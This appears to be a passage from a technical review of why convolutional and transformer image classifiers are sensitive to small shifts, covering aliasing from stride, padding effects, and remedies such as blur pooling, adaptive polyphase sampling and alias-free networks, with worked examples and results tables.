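K is the total of the curve B, and it is the same for every i because moving a curve sideways does not change its total. The left side is the sum over the full map, which a shift does not change. The sum over the samples is the full sum divided by K, so a shift does not change it either. The argument extends to images whose parts move by different amounts, provided everything a detector responds to lies within a region that moves as one piece.

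Suppose a detector responds only when an ear is exactly at the centre of its field of view. Its map is a single 1 surrounded by zeros, and a stride of 2 along a row either keeps the 1 or misses it. If the detector responds more broadly, with 1, 2, 1 around the ear, the layer keeps either the 2 or both 1s, so the total is 2 in both cases.

Simoncelli and colleagues proved that a transform can be shiftable only if it keeps at least as many samples as there are distinct frequencies in the filter. Standard wavelets keep only as many values as the original signal had, which is too few, so the team designed transforms that store more.

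Mouton and colleagues take a more favourable view of stride. Stride discards values, but it also shortens movements. At stride 4, a shift of four pixels moves the output by only one place. If neighbouring values are similar, the layer loses little by skipping some of them, and the shorter movement is a net gain. They tested this on small three-layer networks by measuring the similarity between the outputs for original and shifted images. A similarity of 1 means that the two outputs point in the same direction.

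On CIFAR-10, with shifts of up to ten pixels and 2 × 2 max pooling, the similarity was 0.630 without subsampling and 0.610 with a total subsampling factor of 8. With 5 × 5 pooling, which makes neighbouring values more alike, it was 0.618 without subsampling and 0.791 with it. On handwritten digits, which are smoother images, subsampling raised the similarity even with 2 × 2 pooling.

These results are consistent with the stride-one proof, which requires global pooling at the end. If the last layers instead have separate weights for each position, shifting the input still moves an equivariant map relative to those weights and changes the output, so a smaller movement helps. Mouton and colleagues also found that networks with larger pooling windows were more stable but generalised less well.

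### How a nonlinearity undoes blurring

Blurring a signal before sampling it is the standard protection against aliasing, and blur pooling builds this step into a network. This would be enough in a purely linear system, because later linear steps cannot restore the high frequencies that the blur removed, but a ReLU can create new ones. Azulay and Weiss demonstrate this with two signals that each contain a single spike, one position apart. They blur both with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keep every second value.

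| Step | First signal | Its sum | Second signal | Its sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single spike | 0 0 0 1 0 0 0 | 1 | 0 0 1 0 0 0 0 | 1 |
| After the blur | 0 1 4 6 4 1 0 | 16 | 1 4 6 4 1 0 0 | 16 |
| Every second value | 0 4 4 0 | 8 | 1 6 1 0 | 8 |
| ReLU with threshold 5 | 0 0 0 0 | 0 | 0 1 0 0 | 1 |

After sampling, the values differ but the totals agree, because 4 + 4 = 1 + 6 + 1. A ReLU with a threshold of 5 subtracts 5 from each value and sets negative results to zero. The first signal becomes all zeros, while the second has one nonzero value, 6 − 5 = 1. Azulay and Weiss print 6 for this value, which would be right for a unit that passes on any value above the threshold unchanged. The two sums differ either way, so the conclusion stands.

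The sensitivity to shifts remains even with an ideal filter. The weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 weaken fast waves without removing all of them, so Azulay and Weiss repeat the calculation with a filter that removes every wave too fast for the stride. After sampling, the first signal is a single 1 among zeros. The second has two central values of about 0.64, with smaller positive and negative values trailing off on both sides. Both add up to exactly 1, but a ReLU with a threshold of 0.8 reduces the first sum to 0.2 and the second to 0.

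Layers well after the stride can also make a network sensitive to shifts. Azulay and Weiss show that subsampling and then applying more layers gives the same result as applying those layers at full resolution, with their filters spread out to match, and then subsampling. Any fine detail that the later ReLUs create can therefore add to the sensitivity caused by the earlier stride. Blurring is guaranteed to prevent this sensitivity only in special cases, such as a network whose only strided layer is at the very end, with a wide enough blur just before it.

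Elsewhere, the outcome depends on the network's learned weights and thresholds. Training could in principle produce filters smooth enough to prevent aliasing, but in *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) identify places where it cannot. A useful blur must come after the last nonlinearity and before the subsampling step. A ResNet has shortcut connections that carry features past a block of layers, and some of these subsample with a filter one pixel wide. Such a filter can only multiply each value by a weight, which scales slow and fast waves equally, so training cannot turn it into a blur.

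*Measuring Learned Equivariance* (Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters, 2026) measures the effect in one layer, though for rotation instead of shifts. The researchers rotated 256 handwritten digits by about 115 degrees and compared the resulting features with those that exact equivariance would give. Even at full resolution, the relative error was 0.134, because rotating by such an angle requires interpolation. Plain subsampling raised the error to 0.217, an increase of 62%. Blurring before subsampling reduced it to 0.153, removing about three-quarters of the increase.

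Schlesinger and colleagues also tracked centred kernel alignment, a popular score that compares two sets of features by which images they represent similarly. It stayed near 0.999 throughout, so a high score is poor evidence that a layer is free of aliasing.

### Sensitivity by depth

If repeated subsampling and nonlinearities make networks sensitive to shifts, that sensitivity should grow with depth. To test this, Azulay and Weiss took three pretrained networks and trained readout layers at several depths. Each readout is a simple classifier that predicts the ImageNet label from the features of one intermediate layer. They then measured how often shifting the crop by one pixel changed each readout's prediction. The prediction changed less than 5% of the time with features from early layers, and more often with features from deeper layers.

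The feature maps suggest why. In the last layer of VGG16, the response was blurred, and its total seemed to stay about the same as the object moved. In the two more modern networks, the responses were sharper, and a late feature map could respond when the object was in one position but not at all when it was in another.

The experiment cannot isolate the effect of stride, because nonlinearities and padding accumulate with depth too. The readouts also differ in accuracy and margin size, and both affect the flip rate. Zhang's heatmaps are stronger evidence about stride because they involve no readout or borders, and they show a loss of equivariance exactly where the network subsamples.

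### Borders reveal position

The stride-one proof assumes an image without edges. Near the border of a real image, a filter extends past the picture, and most networks fill the missing positions with zeros. This zero padding keeps the feature map the same size as its input but makes the border different from the interior.

A filter with weights 1, 0, 0 copies each value one place to the right. It turns 1 0 0 0 into 0 1 0 0, but it turns 0 0 0 1 into all zeros because the copied 1 would land outside the image. Global max pooling therefore returns 1 for an object at the left edge and 0 for the same object at the right edge, even without subsampling.

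Kayhan and van Gemert (2020) showed in *On Translation Invariance in CNNs* that convolutional networks can learn to use a patch's absolute position. They trained a network with one 5 × 5 filter, zero padding, a ReLU and global max pooling to classify images by whether a patch was at the top left or the bottom right. The network made no errors, although the patches were identical and a shift-invariant network could only have guessed.

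The effect reaches far into the image because each layer carries it further inwards. Kayhan and van Gemert placed small ImageNet photographs in one of two positions on a black background and added ever wider black margins. ResNet-18 could still distinguish the positions with a 128-pixel margin, and every pixel in a standard 224-pixel input is within 112 pixels of an edge. Networks with filters learned on ImageNet detected position at wider margins than networks with random filters, so ordinary training seems to strengthen the effect.

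Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) found in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?* that networks can encode position without being trained to report it. They froze networks trained on ImageNet and trained one small layer to turn the networks' features into a picture that brightens steadily from left to right. On natural photographs, the correlation with the correct picture was 0.74 for VGG16 and 0.93 for ResNet-152, compared with 0.01 without a pretrained network. On plain black images, which contain no clue to position, ResNet-152 still reached 0.99. In VGG16, the correlation rose from 0.10 for the first block of layers to 0.66 for the fifth.

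When Islam and colleagues removed the zero padding from VGG16, its correlation fell from 0.74 to 0.38. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (2021), found that zero padding encodes more absolute position than other common kinds of padding.

It would be wrong to conclude that networks without padding are safe. Kayhan and van Gemert trained networks to say whether a red block was to the left or the right of a green one. In training, one arrangement always appeared near the top of the image and the other near the bottom. They then tested the networks with these heights swapped:

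| Border handling | Accuracy, same heights | Accuracy, swapped heights |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding, output the same size as the input | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding, which wraps around | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Wider zero padding, so that every weight meets every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

The network without padding relied entirely on height. Its filters never centre on the outermost pixels, so they apply fewer of their weights to those pixels than to pixels in the middle. The widest zero padding removed the effect, so the cause is this uneven treatment rather than the zeros themselves. Islam and colleagues removed the padding from a network that had been trained with it, so their result does not show what a network trained without padding would learn.

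Global pooling can preserve information about position because it adds up each feature map separately. If some channels respond more strongly to an object when it is near the left edge, the totals still depend on where the object is. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (2021) identifies this encoding by channel as the way position information survives pooling.

Borders also affect the stability of predictions. Kayhan and van Gemert trained ResNets on 200 ImageNet classes and measured how often a network gave an image the same label under two random diagonal shifts of 1 to 64 pixels. For ResNet-18, this consistency was 86.4% with ordinary padding and 88.4% with wider padding. Blur pooling alone gave 88.3%, and the two together gave 90.0%. The combined gain is almost the sum of the separate gains, as one would expect if borders and aliasing are separate causes. However, part of the improvement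 may come from better classifiers, because the wider padding also raised accuracy on shifted images from 79.4% to 82.7%.

Newer work has found the same border effects outside image classification. In one signal-processing network in *Don't Think It Twice* (2024), padding zeros influenced more than half the activations after the fifth layer. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) describes a group of units in a recent convolutional model that responded strongly to every stimulus. These units lay at the edges of feature maps, and the group disappeared when the researchers sampled only from the central regions.

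### A network without subsampling

Azulay and Weiss also tested the stride-one proof. On CIFAR-10, they trained two networks modelled on AlexNet, an influential design from 2012, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy. They then tested both on shrunken images, using the black embedding protocol. The network without subsampling was perfectly invariant, although it had never seen images of those sizes in training. The black frame probably helped, because a border that meets only uniform black contributes the same amount before and after a small shift.

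The result shows that a network can do without stride and lose no accuracy, at least on 32-pixel images with ten classes.

The obstacle is computing cost. Mouton and colleagues give the standard formula, in which the work in a convolutional layer grows with

(input channels) × (filter width)² × (output channels) × (output width)²

Removing a stride of 2 doubles the width and height of the output of every layer from that point on, which quadruples the computation in those layers. A typical ImageNet network reduces a 224-pixel image to a final map of 7 × 7, or 49 positions. Without subsampling, that map would have 224 × 224 = 50,176 positions, and its layer would need about a thousand times as much computation. Memory for the feature maps grows in the same proportion. Azulay and Weiss judged removing subsampling infeasible for large images.

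## Network designs that reduce sensitivity to shifts

Removing subsampling requires too much computation on large images, so designers have looked for ways to keep it while reducing the sensitivity to shifts it causes. However they change the subsampling layers, the final layers must also discard information about position. Global average pooling is the simplest way to do this, and it requires the least computation of all the remedies.

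### Averaging away position

In an April 2026 study, Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tested averaging on its own. They froze the convolutional layers of a pretrained VGG-16 and trained new final layers on 160 ImageNet classes, using 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. The baseline had fully connected layers. A version called Final replaced these with global average pooling. Another version, Multi, averaged the feature maps after every max-pooling step and passed all the averages to the last layer.

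The team then moved the test images by up to 50 pixels in each direction. They measured relative loss, which is accuracy on centred images minus accuracy on shifted ones. Average relative loss fell from 0.09 in the baseline to 0.05 in Multi and 0.06 in Final. The number of trainable weights also fell, from 5.2 million to about 236,000 in Multi and 82,000 in Final.

Multi loses the least accuracy when images are shifted, but Final is probably the better network. Averaged over all positions, accuracy was 64% for the baseline, 63.6% for Multi and 66.4% for Final. Adding back each network's loss gives an estimated accuracy on centred images of about 73%, 69% and 72%. Multi therefore loses less partly because it starts lower, while Final starts only about one point below the baseline.

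Alabau-Bosque and colleagues tiled copies of each image into a mosaic and cut a shifted window from it to avoid black borders. This is the same as a cyclic shift, so the results give little evidence about the effect of new content entering the frame. The max-pooling layers still subsample, so the periodic losses that the team found with digits remain.

Averaging did not help with rotation or changes of scale either. Every version lost accuracy steadily as the images were rotated further, up to 20 degrees, and Multi did worst. A filter that responds to vertical edges responds differently to tilted ones, and averaging its responses over the image does not remove the difference.

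### Blurring before subsampling

Early convolutional networks downsampled by averaging neighbouring values, which blurs the feature map slightly. Designers later switched to max pooling because it gave better accuracy, and treated the two methods as alternatives. Zhang observed in 2019 that a network can use both. Max pooling with a stride of 2 takes the largest value in a window at every position and then discards every second result. Blur pooling inserts a blur between these two steps.

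In Zhang's eight-number example, taking the larger of each neighbouring pair gives 0 1 1 1 0 1 1 1. A blur with weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 turns this into 0.5 0.75 1 0.75 0.5 0.75 1 0.75. Keeping every second value then gives 0.5 1 0.5 1 for the original input and 0.75 0.75 0.75 0.75 for the shifted one. Both outputs average 0.75, whereas plain max pooling gave averages of 0.5 and 1.

Strided convolutions need a similar change. The network applies the convolution at stride 1, then a ReLU, and then blurs and subsamples the result. Zhang left the first strided convolution unchanged in the ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet models to limit the extra computation.

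The table shows Zhang's ImageNet results for a blur five values wide, with weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1. Consistency here is how often a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted crops of the same photograph.

| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, blurred | Consistency, original | Consistency, blurred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.6% | 56.6% | 78.2% | 82.5% |
| VGG16 | 71.6% | 72.3% | 88.5% | 90.2% |
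| ResNet-18 | 69.7% | 71.4% | 85.1% | 88.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.2% | 77.0% | 89.2% | 91.3% |
| ResNet-101 | 77.4% | 77.9% | 89.8% | 91.7% |
| DenseNet121 | 74.4% | 75.0% | 88.8% | 90.4% |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.9% | 72.5% | 86.5% | 87.8% |

In ResNet-50, blurring removed about a fifth of the disagreements between crops. This improvement is modest, but larger than the 0.6 points of consistency gained by doubling the number of layers. Accuracy also rose in all nine networks in the study, which surprised Zhang because a blur discards information. A half-point gain in only one network could have been chance, because Zhang trained the blurred networks but used off-the-shelf models for the originals.

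Blurring improves consistency less when data augmentation already includes random shifts. In tests with cyclic shifts on CIFAR-10, a blur seven values wide raised the consistency of a VGG network from 88.1% to 98.1% when the network was trained without shifted images. When training included random shifts, the blur raised consistency only from 96.6% to 98.8%, and accuracy on shifted images fell from 93.8% to 93.2%.

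Zhang also trained the blur weights, starting from the five-value blur. Accuracy held steady, but consistency fell from 98.4% to 97.3%, probably because training does not directly reward invariance.

The widest filter added 12.3% to the time a VGG network needs to process an image. Blurring therefore adds little processing time, but it does not guarantee shift invariance in a network with ReLUs. Azulay and Weiss found that a one-pixel shift still changed the top prediction of networks with blurring up to 20% of the time on unusual images.

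### Choosing the grid from the image

At stride 2, a one-pixel shift swaps the values at the odd and even positions along a row. Chaman and Dokmanić therefore choose which positions to keep based on the values. Their method, adaptive polyphase sampling, keeps whichever of the possible grids has the highest energy (the sum of its squared values).

The example below uses an invented row of six numbers and cyclic shifts.

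| Input | Positions 1, 3, 5 | Energy | Positions 2, 4, 6 | Energy | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 0 1 2 0 1 | 4 1 0 | 17 | 0 2 1 | 5 | 4 1 0 |
| Shifted by one: 1 4 0 1 2 0 | 1 0 2 | 5 | 4 1 0 | 17 | 4 1 0 |
| Shifted by two: 0 1 4 0 1 2 | 0 4 1 | 17 | 1 0 2 | 5 | 0 4 1 |

The output always contains the values 4, 1 and 0 in the same cyclic order, so its average never changes. An ordinary layer would always keep positions 1, 3 and 5, so the average of its output would drop from 5/3 to 1 after the one-pixel shift.

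In two dimensions, a stride of 2 gives four possible grids. The layer adds up the energy over all channels and uses one grid for all of them. A shortcut connection in a ResNet must use the same grid as the main path, or the two sets of features would not line up.

This method makes the original and the shifted image alias in exactly the same way, rather than preventing aliasing. A later ReLU preserves the invariance because it acts on identical values. The invariance does not depend on the weights, and Chaman and Dokmanić measured 100% consistency before any training.

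The grid can also be chosen for having the largest single value, the largest sum of absolute values, or the least energy. In tests of these alternatives, consistency stayed at 100% and accuracy varied by less than 0.3 percentage points. These rules work because they depend on the values in each grid, not on where the grid starts.

On ImageNet, with cyclic shifts of up to 32 pixels, adaptive sampling raised the consistency of a ResNet-18 from 80.4% to 100% and its accuracy from 64.9% to 67.1%. Neither network had trained on shifted images, which exaggerates the accuracy gain. On CIFAR-10, training with random shifts made the accuracies almost equal, and an ordinary ResNet-50 scored slightly higher (94.8%) than one that combined adaptive sampling with a blur (94.4%).

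The guarantee has two minor exceptions. If two grids have exactly the same energy, the rule does not select between them consistently, which affected at most 10 of the 50,000 ImageNet test images. The size of the feature map has a larger effect. When a row has an odd number of positions, wrapping around the edge mixes the two grids, and consistency on images 30 pixels wide was 98.1%. The method also increased the time for a ResNet-18's forward pass by 46%, from 8.15 to 11.88 milliseconds.

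*Accurate Shift Invariant Convolutional Neural Networks Using Gaussian-Hermite Moments*, from March 2026, uses the content of the feature map in a different way. Its method, Gaussian-Hermite Sampling, works as follows:

1. Find the position of the largest value in the feature map.
2. Centre a set of smooth curves on that position, wrapping around at the edges. Each curve is a bell shape multiplied by a polynomial, and the set runs from broad curves to rapidly oscillating ones.
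3. Measure how strongly each curve is present in the map.
4. Build a smaller map from these measurements.

A cyclic shift moves the maximum and everything around it by the same amount, so the measurements stay the same. The paper uses this to prove exact invariance to cyclic shifts by whole pixels. The proof requires a single maximum. No ties occurred in the experiments, but the paper suggests comparing small neighbourhoods if one does.

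Unlike the output of adaptive polyphase sampling, which moves with the object, the smaller map is always in the same place, wherever the object was. The network therefore no longer needs global pooling to be invariant, but a system that has to locate objects would need to store the position of the maximum separately.

The new method and adaptive polyphase sampling both reached 100% consistency for four ResNets on CIFAR-10 and for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, so any advantage of the new method is in accuracy. On CIFAR-100, its accuracy was 77.9%, compared with 77.1% for adaptive polyphase sampling. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the paper reports 95.5% in one place and 95.0% in another for the new method, compared with 94.5% for adaptive polyphase sampling. For the smaller ResNet-20, the two methods were equally accurate.

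In the paper's timing test, a Gaussian-Hermite layer took 2.71 milliseconds, about ten times as long as max pooling (0.27 milliseconds), and adaptive polyphase sampling took 2.56 milliseconds. These times are for the downsampling layer alone, so the slowdown of a full network would be much smaller. The paper lists the computation needed for large feature maps as the method's main limitation, and it reports no ImageNet results.

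### Shifts by a fraction of a pixel

When a camera turns slowly, the scene rarely moves by a whole number of pixels. After a half-pixel shift, none of the available sampling grids contains the original values. Michaeli and colleagues therefore returned to preventing aliasing, this time in every layer.

For subsampling, an ideal filter replaces the short blur. The layer converts the feature map into frequencies, removes those too high for the new grid, and converts the rest back. The nonlinearity is harder to handle. A ReLU puts sharp corners in a smooth signal, and these contain arbitrarily high frequencies, so no finite resolution can fully represent the result.

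A polynomial creates only a limited range of new frequencies. For example, squaring a wave at most doubles its frequency:

cos²(θ) = 1/2 + (1/2) cos(2θ)

The alias-free network uses a polynomial of degree 2 with coefficients learned in training:

y = a₀ + a₁x + a₂x²

In the alias-free network of Michaeli and colleagues, each activation layer doubles the resolution of the feature map before applying a polynomial, which makes room for the higher frequencies the polynomial creates. The layer then removes the frequencies that the original grid cannot represent and returns to that grid. Michaeli and colleagues proved that this whole step is equivariant to fractional shifts. If every other layer is also equivariant and the network ends with global averaging, its output is exactly invariant to these shifts.

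They built the network from ConvNeXt in stages, which shows what each change contributed. Consistency here is for random cyclic shifts.

| Cumulative change | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified ConvNeXt | 82.1% | 94.8% | 92.0% |
| Polynomial in place of the usual nonlinearity | 81.8% | 95.1% | 92.7% |
| Ideal filter before subsampling | 79.0% | 96.6% | 96.6% |
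| Extra nonlinearity before the first subsampling | 81.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Normalisation by layer instead of by pixel | 80.7% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| Higher resolution around each polynomial | 81.0% | 100% | 100% |

Even with ideal filters at every subsampling step, about 3% of predictions changed. The design in the last row removed these changes by treating the nonlinearity. This result supports Azulay and Weiss's argument that blurring before subsampling is not enough.

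Adding the ideal low-pass filter to ConvNeXt initially caused a sharp drop in accuracy, because the network subsamples the image before applying any nonlinearity. Filtering at that point is equivalent to giving the network a lower-resolution image. Adding a nonlinearity before the filter lets the first layer convert fine detail into lower-frequency signals before the filter removes it.

The alias-free network is 1.1 percentage points less accurate than ConvNeXt on centred images, but more accurate when each image is shifted to the worst position. With shifts in half-pixel steps, ConvNeXt classified 73.7% of images correctly at every position, the adaptive polyphase version 79.7% and the alias-free network 81.0%. On a grid that also included thirds, quarters and finer fractions of a pixel, the polyphase version scored 76.3%, slightly below ConvNeXt's 77.8%.

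This robustness increased training time on eight GPUs from 84 to 418 hours and processing time per image from 1.39 to 9.16 milliseconds. Michaeli and colleagues expect that a custom GPU routine could remove much of this slowdown, since one made training a related image generator about ten times faster.

The proof also assumes that the image contains no detail too fine for its pixels to represent. Diffraction in the lens helps by removing the finest detail before light reaches the sensor. But the camera then processes the image nonlinearly, which can break the equivariance before the network receives the image.

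Michaeli and Soudry applied the same approach to a transformer in October 2025. A vision transformer usually first cuts the image into patches, often 16 pixels wide, which amounts to a convolution with a stride of 16. A filter suited to that stride would remove most of the image's detail. Their Alias-Free ViT instead reduces the resolution by the same factor through several convolutions with smaller strides, and filters the signal before each reduction.

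Alias-Free ViT also changes attention, the step in which patches exchange information. Standard attention applies a softmax to comparisons between patches, which breaks equivariance when the image moves by a fraction of a patch. Alias-Free ViT instead compares channels, multiplying two channels position by position and adding up the products. If both channels shift together, the products move but their total stays the same, as in global pooling. The network uses these totals as weights for mixing the channels and applies the same weights at every position, so the output shifts with the input.

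Michaeli and Soudry used ImageNet and cyclic shifts to compare their design with the unmodified XCiT transformer and with a version of XCiT that uses adaptive polyphase sampling.

| Network | Accuracy | Consistency, whole-pixel shifts | Consistency, half-pixel shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| XCiT-Nano | 70.4% | 83.7% | 82.0% |
| XCiT-Nano, polyphase | 68.4% | 100% | 87.5% |
| XCiT-Nano, alias-free | 70.5% | 99.2% | 98.7% |
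| XCiT-Small | 82.0% | 91.4% | 89.8% |
| XCiT-Small, polyphase | 81.3% | 100% | 94.0% |
| XCiT-Small, alias-free | 81.8% | 99.5% | 99.4% |

The accuracies of the unmodified and alias-free networks are too close to tell which is more accurate. Another table in the paper lists the Nano model's half-pixel consistency as 99.4% instead of 98.7%, which would not change the comparison.

Unlike the convolutional version, Alias-Free ViT has no exact guarantee of consistency under shifts, because it uses GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU. Replacing GELU with polynomials raised consistency under whole-pixel shifts to 99.7% but lowered accuracy to 65.8%, so Michaeli and Soudry kept GELU and accepted a few changed predictions.

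When trained from scratch on CIFAR-100, a small dataset, the alias-free version of the Small model reached 83.4% accuracy, compared with 85.3% for the unmodified version. Starting from ImageNet weights removed the difference. Training the alias-free version on ImageNet took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the unmodified version and 98 for the polyphase version.

### The guarantees compared

The table lists what each design guarantees when all its conditions hold. The overhead figures come from different networks and hardware, so they are only a rough guide.

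| Design | Exact guarantee | Main conditions | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global average pooling in VGG-16 | None beyond shifts that match the total stride | Wrap-around borders | Fewer weights; little change in accuracy |
| Blur pooling | None in a network with ReLUs | – | Up to 12% more time per image |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | Whole-pixel cyclic shifts | Wrap-around borders, feature maps that the stride divides evenly, no ties in energy | 46% more time per image in ResNet-18 |
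| Gaussian-Hermite Sampling | Whole-pixel cyclic shifts | Wrap-around borders, a single largest value | About ten times the time of a max-pooling layer |
| Alias-free convolutional network | Whole-pixel and fractional cyclic shifts | Wrap-around borders, sinc interpolation | 1.1 points of accuracy; five times the training time |
| Alias-Free ViT | None, but about 99% consistency | Wrap-around borders, sinc interpolation | Seven times the training time |

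Adaptive polyphase sampling takes the least computation to guarantee exact invariance to whole-pixel cyclic shifts. The extra computation in alias-free designs is worthwhile only if fractional shifts matter. None of the guarantees covers deliberate changes to pixel values, and Michaeli and colleagues cite evidence that focusing on cyclic shifts can make networks more vulnerable to such attacks.

### Why the guarantees fail for a moving camera

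The proofs depend on a cyclic shift only rearranging an image's pixels, but when a camera turns, some pixels leave the frame and new ones replace them.

Adaptive polyphase sampling can change its output when a shift brings a new pixel into the frame. From the invented row 4 0 1 2 0 1, it selects 4 1 0. Suppose the camera moves by one pixel, so that the 1 at the right leaves the frame and a bright pixel with value 5 enters at the left. The row becomes 5 4 0 1 2 0. Positions 1, 3 and 5 now hold 5 0 2, with an energy of 29, while positions 2, 4 and 6 hold 4 1 0, with an energy of 17. The method therefore selects 5 0 2. One new pixel at the edge has changed every value in the output, although the other five input pixels only moved.

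In a real feature map, one new column adds only a small part of the total energy, so it changes which grid is selected only when two grids are nearly tied. Gaussian-Hermite Sampling has a similar weakness, because a new object at the edge can become the maximum and re-centre the whole map. The alias-free networks do not select a grid or a centre, but their ideal filters treat the image as periodic, so content that enters at the left edge also affects values near the right edge.

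The exact guarantees also don't hold with ordinary zero padding, because they require every convolution to wrap around the image. Chaman and Dokmanić note that a wide enough band of zeros around each image would prevent these border effects, but it would take more memory and computation.

The combined effect was measured on CIFAR-10 with ordinary zero padding. Three pixels of zeros were added around each image, and random 32-pixel crops were taken from the result. None of the networks had trained on shifted images.

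| Downsampling method | Consistency, ResNet-18 | Consistency, ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stride | 90.8% | 90.4% |
| Blur, five values wide | 95.1% | 94.7% |
| Adaptive polyphase sampling | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| Both | 96.3% | 96.0% |

Under these conditions, the method with an exact guarantee for cyclic shifts did about as well as a simple blur. Combining the two worked better than either alone, but about 4% of predictions still changed. The alias-free designs also improved on their unmodified versions under crop shifts, but they were not fully invariant either.

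## Why networks are more stable on typical images

A guarantee of stability under cyclic shifts does not cover camera movement, and standard networks have no guarantee at all. Any further stability has to come from training. Azulay and Weiss argue that training makes networks stable, but only on images that resemble the training data.

A network can answer correctly on every random crop by learning smooth filters that avoid aliasing, which would make it stable on any image. It can also learn features that happen to work for the crops in the training set. Either solution can bring the loss, a measure of error on the training images, to zero.

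Azulay and Weiss call a recognition system fully translation invariant if it gives the same output for any pattern and a shifted copy of it. A partially invariant system does this only for training patterns and patterns similar to them. A classifier that uses only the strength of each wave in an image, and ignores where the peaks lie, is fully invariant. A network with global pooling and no subsampling is also fully invariant, apart from effects at the borders. Their example of partial invariance is a support vector machine trained on shifted copies of each training pattern.

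Partial invariance would explain why Chaman and Dokmanić found that networks trained on shifted images became less stable on upside-down test images. Turning an image upside down makes it unlike the training data but doesn't make the subsampling any coarser. Shifman and Weiss similarly warn that a classifier that is robust on one task may not compute a robust representation of an arbitrary image.

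### The photographer's bias

Partial invariance would be almost as good as full invariance if the training set showed objects at every size and position. To find out how far ImageNet falls short of this, Azulay and Weiss marked the dogs' eyes by hand in the Tibetan terrier category. The eyes cluster in one part of the frame, and the distance between them, which indicates how large the dog appears, falls mostly within a narrow range. They also applied a chi-squared test, which compares observed counts with those expected if there were no preference, to all the ImageNet categories. They describe the dataset as extremely biased in the size and location of objects.

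Random crops cannot fully correct this. Cutting out part of a photograph and enlarging it makes the dog fill more of the frame, so crops of close-ups never show a small, distant dog.

Researchers who study human vision use a similar term, photographer bias, for the habit of placing the subject at the centre of a picture. According to *Is CLIP Cross-Eyed?* (2026), people tend to look at the centre partly because of this bias and partly because looking there first is a useful strategy. The paper raises the same concern about CLIP, a family of models trained on captioned images, and uses synthetic pictures to isolate the effect of an object's position.

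### Shrinking the picture

One-pixel shifts changed predictions two to three times as often when the photograph was small and surrounded by black as when it was an ordinary crop. The cause could be the black frame itself, or the small picture could be too unlike the training data. To test which, Azulay and Weiss kept the frame and varied the size of the picture inside it. VGG16 and ResNet50 take inputs 224 pixels wide, and InceptionResNetV2 takes inputs 299 pixels wide.

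A one-pixel shift or enlargement changed the prediction about 10% of the time when pictures were close to 220 pixels wide. The rate rose to about 30% for the more modern networks when pictures were close to 100 pixels wide. The protocol was the same for both sizes, so the embedding alone cannot explain the higher rate.

However, shrinking a picture changes more than its resemblance to the training data. Each pixel becomes a larger share of the picture's width, 1% at 100 pixels wide compared with less than 0.5% at 220. The same outlines also span fewer pixels, so brightness changes faster from one pixel to the next, and subsampling may do more damage. Part of the increase could therefore occur even in a network that had learned no invariance from its training data.

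### Measuring typicality

A more direct test leaves the pictures at their normal size and compares typical photographs with unusual ones. Because pixel differences are a poor measure of visible change, Azulay and Weiss compared features:

1. They took 1,000 random photographs from the ImageNet validation set and cropped each to its centre.
2. They ran each one through ResNet50 and recorded its features after global average pooling, the last step before the class scores.
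3. They calculated the correlation between these features and those of every image in the training set.
4. They averaged the ten highest correlations.

As a formula:

typicality(x) = (1/10) Σ_i corr(φ(x), φ(t_i)), for i from 1 to 10

Here φ(x) is the list of features for image x, and t_1 to t_10 are its ten nearest neighbours in the training set. Centred close-ups of dogs score high, and images of distant dogs among other objects score low.

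They then shifted each crop by one pixel. For the most typical images, both the flip rate and the mean absolute change in probability were close to zero. For the least typical, the flip rate approached 30%. Every image went through the crop protocol, so an unfamiliar kind of transformation cannot explain the difference.

The curves for the three networks were also similar, although VGG16, ResNet50 and InceptionResNetV2 have quite different designs. Azulay and Weiss attribute this to the networks' shared training set. The crop protocol's average flip rates of 5% to 14% combine images on which a network is almost perfectly stable with images on which nearly a third of predictions change.

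Three networks with Zhang's five-value blur also made stable predictions on typical images, but their flip rates reached as much as 20% on the least typical ones. The rate was about 15% in the black embedding protocol, with pictures of an unfamiliar size. Blurring therefore lowers the flip rate on unusual images, but the rate still depends on typicality.

These results show that a network's sensitivity to small shifts depends on both its architecture and the photographer's bias. Subsampling makes it possible for a one-pixel shift to change the output, and training suppresses this effect on images like those in the training set. If a network's design rules out the effect, as in Azulay and Weiss's network without subsampling, its stability under these shifts doesn't depend on how typical the image is.

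### Training on a wider range of transformations

If networks are stable only on the kinds of images they were trained on, the obvious remedy is to train them on more kinds. Engstrom and colleagues had already shown that adding small pictures on a black background to the training data made networks more stable on such pictures. Azulay and Weiss tested whether the benefit extends beyond those pictures. They trained ResNet50 on CIFAR-10 in three ways: without augmentation, with pictures randomly shrunk and moved on a black background, and with pictures randomly enlarged and cropped. They then measured sensitivity to one-pixel shifts across a range of picture sizes.

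Each kind of augmentation improved stability mainly for the sizes it covered. Training on shrunken pictures did not teach the network a general rule about shifts that worked on enlarged pictures, and training on enlarged pictures did not help much with shrunken ones.

In *On genuine invariance learning without weight-tying*, Moskalev, Sepliarskaia and colleagues (2023) studied what networks learn from augmentation instead. They trained small networks on handwritten digits that were either rotated by quarter turns or shifted cyclically to one of three horizontal positions. One network shared its first-layer weights across all the transformations, which makes it exactly invariant. A second was trained with augmentation alone, and a third with augmentation plus a penalty for any change in its class scores when the digit was transformed. The score change in the table is half the squared distance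 between the lists of scores for the original and the transformed digit.

| Method | Accuracy, rotations | Score change, rotations | Accuracy, shifts | Score change, shifts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared weights | 94.6% | 0.00 | 96.6% | 0.0 |
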